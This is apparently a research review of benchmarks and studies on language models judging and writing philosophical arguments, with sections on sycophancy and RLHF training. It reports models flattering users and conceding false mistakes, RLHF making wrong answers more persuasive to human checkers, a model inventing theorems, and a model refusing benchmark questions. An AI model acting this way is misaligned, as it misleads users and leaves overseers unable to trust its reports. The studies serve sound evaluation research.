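The ranking error also has drawbacks. It can't be calculated for positions with only one critique, and it ignores everything in the rating except the overall score. It also doesn't show when all of a judge's ratings are too high. This matters if a developer wants to know whether a model has written a very strong critique, because an expert should then give about 0.9 to a critique that the judge rates 0.9. The researchers reported both measures and wrote that they weren't yet sure which was better.

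### The models of 2025

Companies have since replaced most of the models in the 2025 ranking, so it is mainly useful as a record of the initial LMCA scores. Each model received a simple prompt that explained the overall score and asked it to think step by step. The ranking errors below come from 856 pairs of critiques on 255 positions. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Ranking error | Custom loss |
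|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | not reported |

A random judge gets each pair wrong half the time, so its error of 0.173 implies that the human ratings in a pair differed by about 0.35 on average. GPT-5's error was a little under a quarter of that difference, but its margin of error, 0.016, was too large to show that GPT-5 was better than Opus 4.1.

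Experts did much better in the validation study. Even before discussion, their ratings had ranking errors of only 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average, compared with 0.068 (margin of error 0.07) for GPT-5. The study included too few critiques to estimate the size of the gap well.

Models sometimes rank differently in the two columns. Gemini 2.5 Flash was better than GPT-5 nano at ordering critiques but had a much worse custom loss. This may be because its ratings were consistently too high, which affects the custom loss but not the ordering. GPT-5 nano would look like a respectable judge by custom loss alone, but it ordered critiques only slightly better than chance.

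The models may also be more capable than their results with the simple prompt suggest. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the post announcing an early release of LMCA, describes extensive work to find prompts that make models rate critiques more like the experts. With those prompts, the models might have had lower errors and ranked in a different order.

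Researchers who don't have the original prompts also can't compare their results directly with published ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used LMCA to check whether an unrelated kind of training had changed models' ability to judge arguments. The prompt behind the published custom losses wasn't available, so the researchers wrote their own version and compared only models that had received the same prompt. A low limit on answer length can also easily make a model look unable to reason. A limit of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer cut off most of Qwen3.8-27B's responses in the middle of its reasoning, so the researchers retested it on a smaller set of critiques with a limit four times as high.

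### Whether extended reasoning helps

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested the effect of extended "thinking" on ten pairs of models. Some pairs were the same model with two different settings, and others were two closely related models. The table gives the ranking errors for seven of the pairs.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
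| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

In the other three pairs, the error changed by 0.007 or less. Across all ten pairs, the error fell in six, rose in three and stayed the same in one, with an average decrease of about 0.001. The margins of error for individual models were around 0.02.

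*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports a comparison with a different result. The researchers first had two models rate critiques without writing any reasoning. For Qwen 3.6-27B, the rating was the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model gave each one as its next output. Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities for Claude Opus 4.8, so the researchers turned off its extended thinking, asked for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers. They then let both models reason before answering, and averaged three ratings.

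| Model | Rating only | Reasoning first | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 | 23% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 | 8% |

The 2025 and 2026 experiments made different comparisons, so we can't conclude from them that models learned to reason about philosophy in between. The 2025 prompt asked every model to think step by step, so even the models without "thinking" wrote out some reasoning first. That experiment tested whether *extended* thinking adds anything to ordinary written reasoning, while the 2026 experiment tested whether reasoning is better than giving a number straight away. Some reasoning may help while much more of it adds little, so both results could be right.

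The 2026 comparison was also small, covered only two models and had no margins of error. Opus 4.8 gained more from reasoning than Qwen did, perhaps because more capable models make better use of it, but two models are too few to establish this. Repeating the 2025 comparison with a current model would show whether extended thinking still adds so little.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) combines the team's three tests: LMCA (60%), the consistency test ACCoRD (20%) and the decision theory questions in DTBench (20%). On each test, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score.

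As Epoch AI explains, a model's LMCA score in the index is the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. This differs from both of the 2025 measures. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. The model in the three-critique example above would have a correlation of 0.68 with the human, or a score of 68.

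Like the ranking error, the correlation doesn't change if a judge's ratings are all too high by the same amount or all half as large as they should be. But it compares critiques of different positions, so it can use positions with only one critique. However, a judge can get a higher correlation by knowing which kinds of critique tend to be weak, such as those written by models, even if it is bad at choosing between critiques of the same position.

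A model would have to reproduce the human ratings perfectly to score 100 on LMCA. Because those ratings contain noise, Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that even the best possible judge would score about 85. They put the ceiling at 100 for ACCoRD and at or very near 100 for DTBench, so the ceiling for the whole index is:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6 (plus or minus 2.1). That is about 17 points below the ceiling, and decision theory probably accounts for very little of the gap. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, which is a score of about 97 after a linear adjustment for guessing. A model with that score loses less than one point on the index. If Opus 5 did about as well, it lost nearly all of its missing points on judging arguments and on consistency.

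Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. From this trend and the ceiling of 85, the researchers loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. A score well above 85 would probably mean either that the experts' ratings were less noisy than the researchers thought, or that the model had learned to predict the raters' personal opinions and mistakes.

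### Whether the index measures more than general capability

Models have improved at almost everything since late 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. This index and the CRI use different scales, so their slopes aren't comparable. But the trends have similar shapes, so the CRI may just be another measure of general capability.

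Some of the older results fit that suspicion. Cooper and colleagues noted that their 2025 ranking agreed with other rankings of models. Several of the models also appear in the general index. The table compares three of them, which are in the same order on both:

| Model | General capability | LMCA ranking error (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 0.115 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 0.094 |

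The August 2026 results provide some evidence on the other side. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside tests, but each scored lower on the CRI than another model from the same company. This would be surprising if the index measured only general capability, unless the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fable 5's score is particularly hard to interpret because it partly reflects the ability of Opus 5, the model that beat it. Fable 5 refused to answer some questions, and the researchers used Opus 5's answers instead.

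A more direct test would be to check whether CRI scores still differ by more than chance among many models with similar general capability. This matters because the researchers want AI to become good at conceptual work early relative to its dangerous abilities. If CRI scores rise only because models are improving at everything, the dangerous abilities are presumably rising too, and the order in which they arrive hasn't changed. A training method that raised a model's CRI score without changing its general capability would be better evidence of progress than the upward trend in scores.

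The index also has a possible conflict of interest, because the team developed it with Anthropic, two of the six authors work there, and an Anthropic model came first. Nothing in the published results suggests that the authors favoured that model. One of the two Anthropic employees, Ethan Perez, also co-wrote the 2025 paper, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3-pro came first and second on the ranking error. But the team chose the weights, the raters and the critiques, and LMCA isn't public. Epoch AI takes its LMCA scores from the index's own leaderboard, so the scores on its website aren't an independent check. An outside group with access to the dataset could rerun the leading models and test whether Opus 5 would still come first with different weights.

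## Judging philosophy written by models

People who bring a philosophical problem to a model usually want it to produce arguments, not just rate someone else's, and a model can be better at one task than the other. In the Counterexample Game, where models attack and repair definitions, Drucker and Mahowald had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 1,200 counterexamples it had written. It rated only 36% of them valid. Rejecting a bad counterexample only requires checking one case, but finding a good one may require searching through many.

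Testing how well a model writes arguments is also harder than testing how well it rates them. Experts can rate a fixed set of critiques once, and researchers can compare every new model's ratings with theirs. But each new model writes new critiques, which someone then has to rate. Researchers have tried using judge models and ordinary readers to do this, and philosophers have described their experience of working with models.

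### Rating new critiques with a judge model

Cooper and colleagues describe a way to use LMCA to test how well models write critiques. It starts with a position whose existing critiques already have expert ratings:

1. Model A writes a new critique of the position.
2. Model B, the judge, receives the rubric and the existing critiques with their ratings.
3. Model B rates the new critique.

The rated examples show the judge how strict the experts were. For instance, four experts gave overall ratings between 0.27 and 0.35 to the objection that approval voting doesn't remove the need for strategic voting. If model A writes a more confused version of this objection, the judge can infer that it deserves a lower rating. If model A instead objects that approval voting can elect a candidate who is almost nobody's favourite, the examples are less useful, and the judge has to work out how much the objection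 matters.

Cooper and colleagues call the judge's ratings "fairly accurate" but give no figure. An easy check would be to hide the rating of an existing critique and see whether the judge can predict it from the others. This wouldn't show how the judge handles critiques from a more capable model, whose mistakes may be more convincing. Testing that would require experts to rate a sample of the new critiques without seeing the judge's ratings.

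The Conceptual Reasoning Index doesn't yet measure how well models write arguments, though the team hopes to add this. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team has used judge models to speed up its search for prompts that make models write better critiques. A prompt chosen this way may produce critiques that match the judge's biases rather than better ones. At least one untrained judge, the Qwen model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, favored bad critiques written by models.

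### How often experts agree with a judge's approval

The Counterexample Game provides more detailed evidence about the accuracy of a judge model. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 of the counterexamples that Opus 4.5 wrote. Opus accepted 60% of them, while the human raters accepted 32% on average. The table compares each of the 300 human verdicts with Opus's verdict on the same counterexample.

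| | Human accepts | Human rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 |

The human raters agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. A judge like this could be useful for discarding bad counterexamples, though its approval is weak evidence that a counterexample is good.

Some of the disagreement is because the task is difficult. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of human raters and 0.42 between Opus and the majority of the humans. So apart from its leniency, Opus judged about as well as a person.

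One counterexample, meant to show that a definition of "game" was too narrow, described children who play make-believe without any fixed rules. Four of the five human raters rejected it because they didn't think that make-believe without rules is a game. Opus accepted it, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify such play as a game. This appeal to authority is rather odd, since game theorists study strategic decisions, not children's play. The human raters typically wrote much shorter comments, such as "seems totally fine", and were more likely to admit that they were unsure.

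Models also ran out of good counterexamples quickly. Opus judged 69% of its first counterexamples valid, but only 17–30% of those it wrote from the sixth round on. In a longer version with three older models taking turns, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. The models mostly added special cases to the definitions, often in response to invalid counterexamples.

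Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers do improve their definitions over long periods. But they didn't test people on the same task, and a person who had to attack and repair a definition of "friend" 50 times in a row might also end up with a long list of exceptions.

### MoReBench

A judge model may be more reliable if it answers many narrow questions instead of giving one overall verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) takes this approach to moral reasoning. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas, most of which are about advising a person, while the rest require an AI system to act by itself. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. There are 23,018 criteria in total, from 53 experts.

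Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A response gets full marks if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight. The largest group, about 39% of the criteria, covers identifying relevant considerations. Another 24% cover explaining how those considerations relate to one another, and the rest cover clarity, helpfulness and avoiding harm.

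A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion. Two human experts who did the same task agreed with a kappa of 0.75, far higher than the raters in the Counterexample Game. The tasks differ, but this suggests that people agree more easily about whether a text mentions a consideration than about whether an argument succeeds. The chosen judge, GPT-oss-120b, had an F1 score of 76% against the experts' labels on the group of responses where it did worst. GPT-5 scored 77% but cost about 80 times as much.

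The researchers also checked whether the criteria favour particular conclusions. Experts wrote reasoning of low, medium and high quality about 30 dilemmas, and the scores differed significantly between the three levels. Other experts wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of high-quality reasoning averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that a response can score well on either side of a dilemma, although 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias.

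The main results are for models' "thinking", the reasoning they write before the answer. The table shows the percentage of criteria that each of four models satisfied, and the average for all 14 models. Newer models have replaced most of them.

| Model | Relevant considerations | Clear process | Logical process | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
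| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score for logic is surprising, because the model was very good at mathematics and programming. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, it missed that students who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in tournaments. *MoReBench* suggests that logical ability in science and mathematics may not transfer easily to moral questions. But the "thinking" that models such as Gemini show to outsiders is usually a summary, which could leave out a consideration the model had thought of.

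Length is a bigger problem, because the overall score favours models that write a lot. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest, probably because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. *MoReBench* has a second score that corrects for this by multiplying the original score by 1,000 and dividing by the average length in characters, but it strongly favours very short answers. A model that scores 80 with an average of 4,000 characters ends up with 20, while one that scores 40 with an average of 1,000 characters keeps its 40.

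Neither score was clearly related to models' results on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, or to how much users liked the models (the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.22). Moral reasoning may be a separate ability, or the scores may depend too much on how models write up their thinking. On LMCA, by contrast, more capable models mostly judge arguments better.

The criteria reward a response for covering the points the experts expected. This is useful for judging advice, since someone deciding whether to report a colleague needs to hear about every serious consideration. It is less suitable for judging philosophical arguments, where one decisive objection can matter more than 20 sensible remarks. A model gets no credit for a consideration that neither expert thought of.

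*MoReBench* also has 150 dilemmas in which the model has to reason according to a particular moral theory. The average scores were 66% for Kant's ethics and 65% for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58% for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 57% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. The gap may exist because the better-known theories appear more often in the training data.

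### Blind comparisons

Some researchers have hidden who wrote each text and asked people to guess the author or compare the texts. In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser published a test of GPT-3, an early language model, which they had fine-tuned on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

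The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly about 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected about 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and people without philosophical training did little better or worse than chance. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, also reports that experts can tell such texts apart better than chance, but less reliably than expected.

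This is an impressive result for such an early model, but it measures imitation. An expert might choose a model's answer because it had Dennett's tone and favourite examples, even if its argument was poor. If Dennett had made a mistake in one of his answers, a perfect imitator would have made the same mistake. And a model that argued much better than Dennett might be easy to identify for that reason.

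Dillion and colleagues (2025) had about 900 Americans rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, the participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

The ratings show that many people would be happy to take moral advice from a model, but they are weaker evidence that the advice is good. Someone who already thinks promises to the dying are binding will probably rate advice to keep one as correct, whatever the reasoning. A newspaper column is also not the best example of what a philosopher can do, because it has to be short and entertaining and may leave out steps a referee would ask for. To compare the reasoning, researchers could give philosophers two pieces of advice that reach the same conclusion and ask which supports it better.

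### Interviews with philosophers

Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 American universities for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), asking how they work and whether models could help. Those with little or no experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a topic of their choice. A few of the philosophers found models useful for teaching undergraduates or for getting to know a topic, but none were convinced that models could reliably help with the difficult parts of their own thinking. They called the models "boring", "anodyne", "bland" and "cowardly".

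Ye and colleagues identify two main complaints. The first is that models were too neutral and detached, and commented on ideas in the abstract without judging them. The second is that models were too passive and waited for instructions. A philosopher often starts with a vague sense that something is wrong with a view, doesn't yet know what to ask for, and needs someone to ask questions and push the idea further.

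These complaints are about models as conversation partners. A model could be dull to talk to but still write a good objection when asked, or be lively but wrong most of the time. Developers can also change a model's manner without improving its reasoning. GPT-4 is now very old, so the interviews are weak evidence of how philosophers would find current models.

### Reports on newer models

Philosophers have disagreed sharply about later models. In late 2024, Rebecca Lowe, who has a PhD in philosophy, wrote that OpenAI's o1 "could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic". She described her chats with the model as much more philosophical than many of her discussions with professional philosophers, but much less philosophical than many others. She also warned that it could contradict itself within a few lines. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported her view in *Gpt could easily get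 a PhD on any philosophical topic*, and many readers disagreed in the comments.

One of these readers was Ben Levinstein, who was trying to get a group of models to write a philosophy paper without human help. He first relied on o1, but it made up theorems and built technical frameworks that didn't make sense. He switched to Claude and banned technical topics.

Another reader posted a conversation in which a paid version of ChatGPT explained the metaphysics of E. J. Lowe, Rebecca Lowe's father, and then criticised it. E. J. Lowe divided reality into four categories. The model's first objection was that these might depend on one another in a circle:

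- A substance needs a kind to make it the thing it is.
- A mode can't exist without a substance.
- An attribute needs modes in order to have instances.

One commenter replied that the model had not identified any circle. This is correct, because attributes depend on modes, modes on substances, and substances on kinds, and the list stops there. To complete the circle, the model needed to argue that kinds depend on one of the other categories, for example because a kind can't exist without substances that belong to it. That might have been a serious objection. The model's actual objection is philosophically sloppy, since it uses the right vocabulary and makes a familiar accusation but leaves out the step that would complete the circle. Another commenter compared the whole conversation to average undergraduate work and thought the objections were particularly weak.

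Such reports aren't a fair sample, because enthusiasts post their best conversations and sceptics post the worst mistakes they can find. The commenters also used different versions of ChatGPT, and some of the complaints were about the free one.

### A published article written mostly by Claude

In August 2026, the leading journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published a paper written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, explains how he produced the paper with Claude. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose and corrected some errors. He compared his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" of a PhD student.

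The article shows that a philosopher and a model can produce publishable work with the model doing most of the writing. It is much weaker evidence about what Claude can do alone, because Goldstein chose a thesis worth defending and noticed when an argument was wrong, which are among the things models seem to find hardest. The journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, also described the publication as an experiment, so the article's novelty may have helped it get published.

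Later that month, the journal banned AI-authored content, as Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports. The ban doesn't imply that the article was bad, since a journal might have other reasons, such as the one in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). According to this argument, the fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that its view is worth considering, even if a model could have produced the same words. Readers can't examine every argument in detail, so they rely on such evidence to decide what to read. If the argument is right, it is a reason to care who wrote a paper, but not a reason against hiding the author in a test of how good the text itself is.

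Peer review is not an ideal test of model-written philosophy either. Referees may mark a paper down if they suspect a model wrote it, or give it the benefit of the doubt if they don't. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises suspicious referees to show the editor examples and not to use AI detectors, whose accuracy is questionable. Some referees may also use models to write their reports, in which case a positive review is only another judge model's rating. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* compares this to secretly submitting a colleague's work, and notes that the publisher Elsevier prohibits it.

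### Whether better arguments would be enough

Some philosophers think all of these tests measure the wrong thing. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Daniel Kaufman argues that philosophy will never produce an agreed collection of truths, since its main disputes have lasted for millennia. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature than to science and expresses the outlook and voice of a particular person, so it matters where the ideas came from. On this view, a model could write excellent critiques and still not be doing what makes philosophy valuable.

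One reply is that Kaufman counted only the failures. Whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question, and people stopped calling it philosophical when they found out how to answer it.

Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, accepts that philosophers may never settle their main disputes but thinks they still produce results. For example, they have learned which objections each theory of mind faces and which versions of the theory avoid them. Much of this work consists of trying one objection or variation after another. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become superhuman at it, as it has begun to do in mathematics by trying one standard technique after another.

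The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A model can make thousands of bad attempts at a proof as long as one succeeds, because a mathematician can check it. Generating thousands of philosophical objections helps only if someone can recognise the good ones. In the Counterexample Game, generating objections was easy, but the models produced fewer and fewer valid ones, and the judge approved many that people rejected. Better judges would make Jimenez-Cordero's prediction more plausible.

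The tests can still be useful if Kaufman is right. Someone who asks a model whether it is wrong to break a promise has good reason to care whether its argument is valid, even if they don't care whether the answer expresses a distinctive outlook.

### How fluent prose misleads different judges

A few findings recur across the different kinds of evidence. The philosophers in Ye and colleagues' study complained that models wouldn't commit themselves, and *MoReBench* found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1, which tended to recommend a "nuanced compromise" without saying what to do. Both the Counterexample Game and the comments on Daily Nous suggest that models write objections readily but often get them wrong. The blind comparisons are more favourable to models, but their participants weren't asked to look for mistakes. Except for Goldstein's article, all of this evidence is about models that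 companies have since replaced.

Fluent writing can mislead all of these judges, for different reasons. Judge models may treat length or formality as a sign of quality. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that a preference for long texts could partly explain why the definitions in their game kept getting longer. A checklist like *MoReBench*'s limits the effect of style on each verdict, but a longer text is still more likely to mention the items on the list.

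Ordinary readers have little reason to reconstruct an argument unless someone asks them to. Advice that is clear and considerate and mentions both sides will seem thoughtful to them even if its conclusion doesn't follow from anything in it.

Experts are more likely to notice a missing step but, as with the vaguer critiques in LMCA, they may also supply it themselves, for instance by thinking of how Lowe's kinds depend on substances. One of Ye and colleagues' interviewees explained that philosophers tend to read published texts charitably because the authors have usually spent a lot of time on the problem. Polish used to be fairly good evidence of this, but a model can write a polished text in seconds, so its polish is much weaker evidence of how much thought went into the argument.

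Researchers could reduce these effects by rewriting human and model critiques of the same position in one plain style, at about the same length, before experts rate them. They could also ask the author of each critique a follow-up question. For example, if a model's critique includes the claim that a theory is circular, a rater can prompt the model for every step of the circle, and give it no credit if any step is missing.

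## Training models to argue and judge more carefully

Developers train models on the judgements of people and other models, and fluent prose can mislead both. If a judge rewards answers that sound careful, training produces more of them, whether or not the reasoning improves. Most of the evidence for this comes from factual questions. In philosophy, researchers have mainly tried to build a better judge.

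### Training on approval

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots for sycophancy. In one experiment, the researchers asked the chatbots to comment on arguments, and added to some requests a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments became more positive or more negative to match, although the arguments were the same. In another experiment, after a chatbot answered a question, the researchers said they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether the chatbot was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

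To look for a cause, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these features to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. People also tended to prefer more truthful responses. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%.

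*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a model on people's preferences, makes wrong answers more plausible. People judged whether a model's answers from before and after RLHF were correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the known answers. After RLHF, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that people accepted) rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming tasks. The researchers used ordinary training methods and didn't try to make the model deceptive.

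They could detect the problem because the questions had known answers. If the same thing happened with questions about free will, the model's ratings would rise, and researchers would have no answer key to check whether it had only become more convincing.

Commercial models have had similar problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

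### How training strengthens a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. They analyse an idealised form of training, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(β × the answer's reward).

Here β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose a user falsely claims that Kant approved of lying whenever it does more good than harm. The original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user the other 80%. The table shows how often the trained model agrees if the reward model scores one kind of answer one point higher than the other.

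| β | Agreement scores 1 point higher | Correction scores 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

The same training can therefore eliminate sycophancy or make it much worse, depending on which answer the reward model scores higher. It has little effect if the original model almost never agrees with the false claim, because there is hardly any agreement to amplify. Models' answers probably vary more on philosophical questions than on simple factual ones, which would give the training more to amplify.

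Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user had a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the rest.

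They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example about Kant, a penalty of one point would stop training from increasing agreement. But the penalty only applies to beliefs that someone has identified as false, and nobody can do that for the belief that people lack free will. Developers could instead test for consistency by checking whether the model agrees both with users who believe in free will and with users who deny it.

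Agreeing with a user is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account by having a judge model classify users' claims in three datasets of human preferences as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The model also rated how far each response agreed with the claims. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more than the other, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

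| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF is the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed. The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is for agreement with true claims, so it is too simple to say that people teach models to flatter them. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own messages and favoured agreement most strongly when their moral claims were invalid. In all three datasets, people preferred more agreement with contested moral claims, which are the closest to philosophy. That isn't necessarily a mistake, but training on these preferences does little to encourage a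 model to raise objections.

Using a judge model instead of people doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rewards from a judge model. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played these values down. The effect is small, even though the researchers had looked for values likely to cause it. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

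### A judge trained on expert ratings

LMCA's ratings record how much experts think an objection weakens a position. This is much closer to what a philosophy judge should measure than preference data, which record the answers people like. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment in fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B to predict LMCA's ratings.

Models usually write out their reasoning before they rate a critique, which complicates training. The researchers would have needed examples of excellent reasoning, but LMCA consists mainly of ratings with few comments. Experts find it much harder to write ideal reasoning than to give a rating. A model that reasons also gives somewhat different ratings each time, so researchers have to average several attempts.

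They therefore used the quicker method described earlier, in which Qwen gives a single digit straight away and its rating is the expected value over the digits 0 to 9. If Qwen gives the digit 3 a probability of 20%, 4 a probability of 50% and 5 a probability of 30%, the rating is

0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1.

This takes one pass through the model and gives the same result every time.

#### The training target

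Suppose an expert's rating corresponds to a 4. The researchers could have trained Qwen to make its expected value equal 4, but Qwen could do this by giving 0 and 8 a probability of 50% each. That would mean the critique was equally likely to be worthless or excellent, when the expert thinks it is mediocre. They could also have trained Qwen to put all its probability on the digit 4, but then a 5 would count as just as wrong as a 9, even though the expert's rating is uncertain and a 5 might be nearly as reasonable.

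Instead, the target was a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on the expert's rating. For a rating of 4 and a standard deviation of one digit, the target would be about 40% for 4, 24% each for 3 and 5, 5% each for 2 and 6, and almost nothing for the rest. Training minimised the cross-entropy between Qwen's probabilities and the target, which is high when Qwen gives little probability to digits that have a high probability in the target. Splitting the probability between 0 and 8 would make the cross-entropy very high, while moving some of it from 4 to 5 would raise it only slightly.

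The researchers also left Qwen's 27 billion original parameters unchanged and trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts their effect. For example, a 5,000 × 5,000 table of parameters contains 25 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter builds its correction to that table by multiplying a 5,000 × 16 table by a 16 × 5,000 table, so training adjusts only 160,000 numbers. This takes less computing power and may make it harder for the model to memorise a few hundred critiques.

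#### Results

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. For each split, they trained Qwen for three passes through the training set and measured its pairwise ranking error on the test set. Training reduced the error on all five splits and closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a good result for a judge that uses so little compute, since the two Claude models reasoned before answering and the researchers averaged three ratings from each.

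Three epochs were too few. When the researchers trained Qwen for 12 epochs on one split, its error was less than half what it had been before training.

| Test critiques | Before training | After 3 epochs | After 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run even used fewer critiques, 262 instead of 343, because the researchers set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation. After 12 epochs, Qwen reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly. This can be a sign of memorisation, but memorising those ratings wouldn't by itself have reduced the error on critiques that Qwen hadn't seen. The main uncertainty is whether the other four splits would improve as much.

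Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. The untrained model rated 29% of the worst model-written critiques in one test set at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model rated none of them that high. But the set had only 58 of these critiques, so the trained model could still overrate as many as 5% of similar ones.

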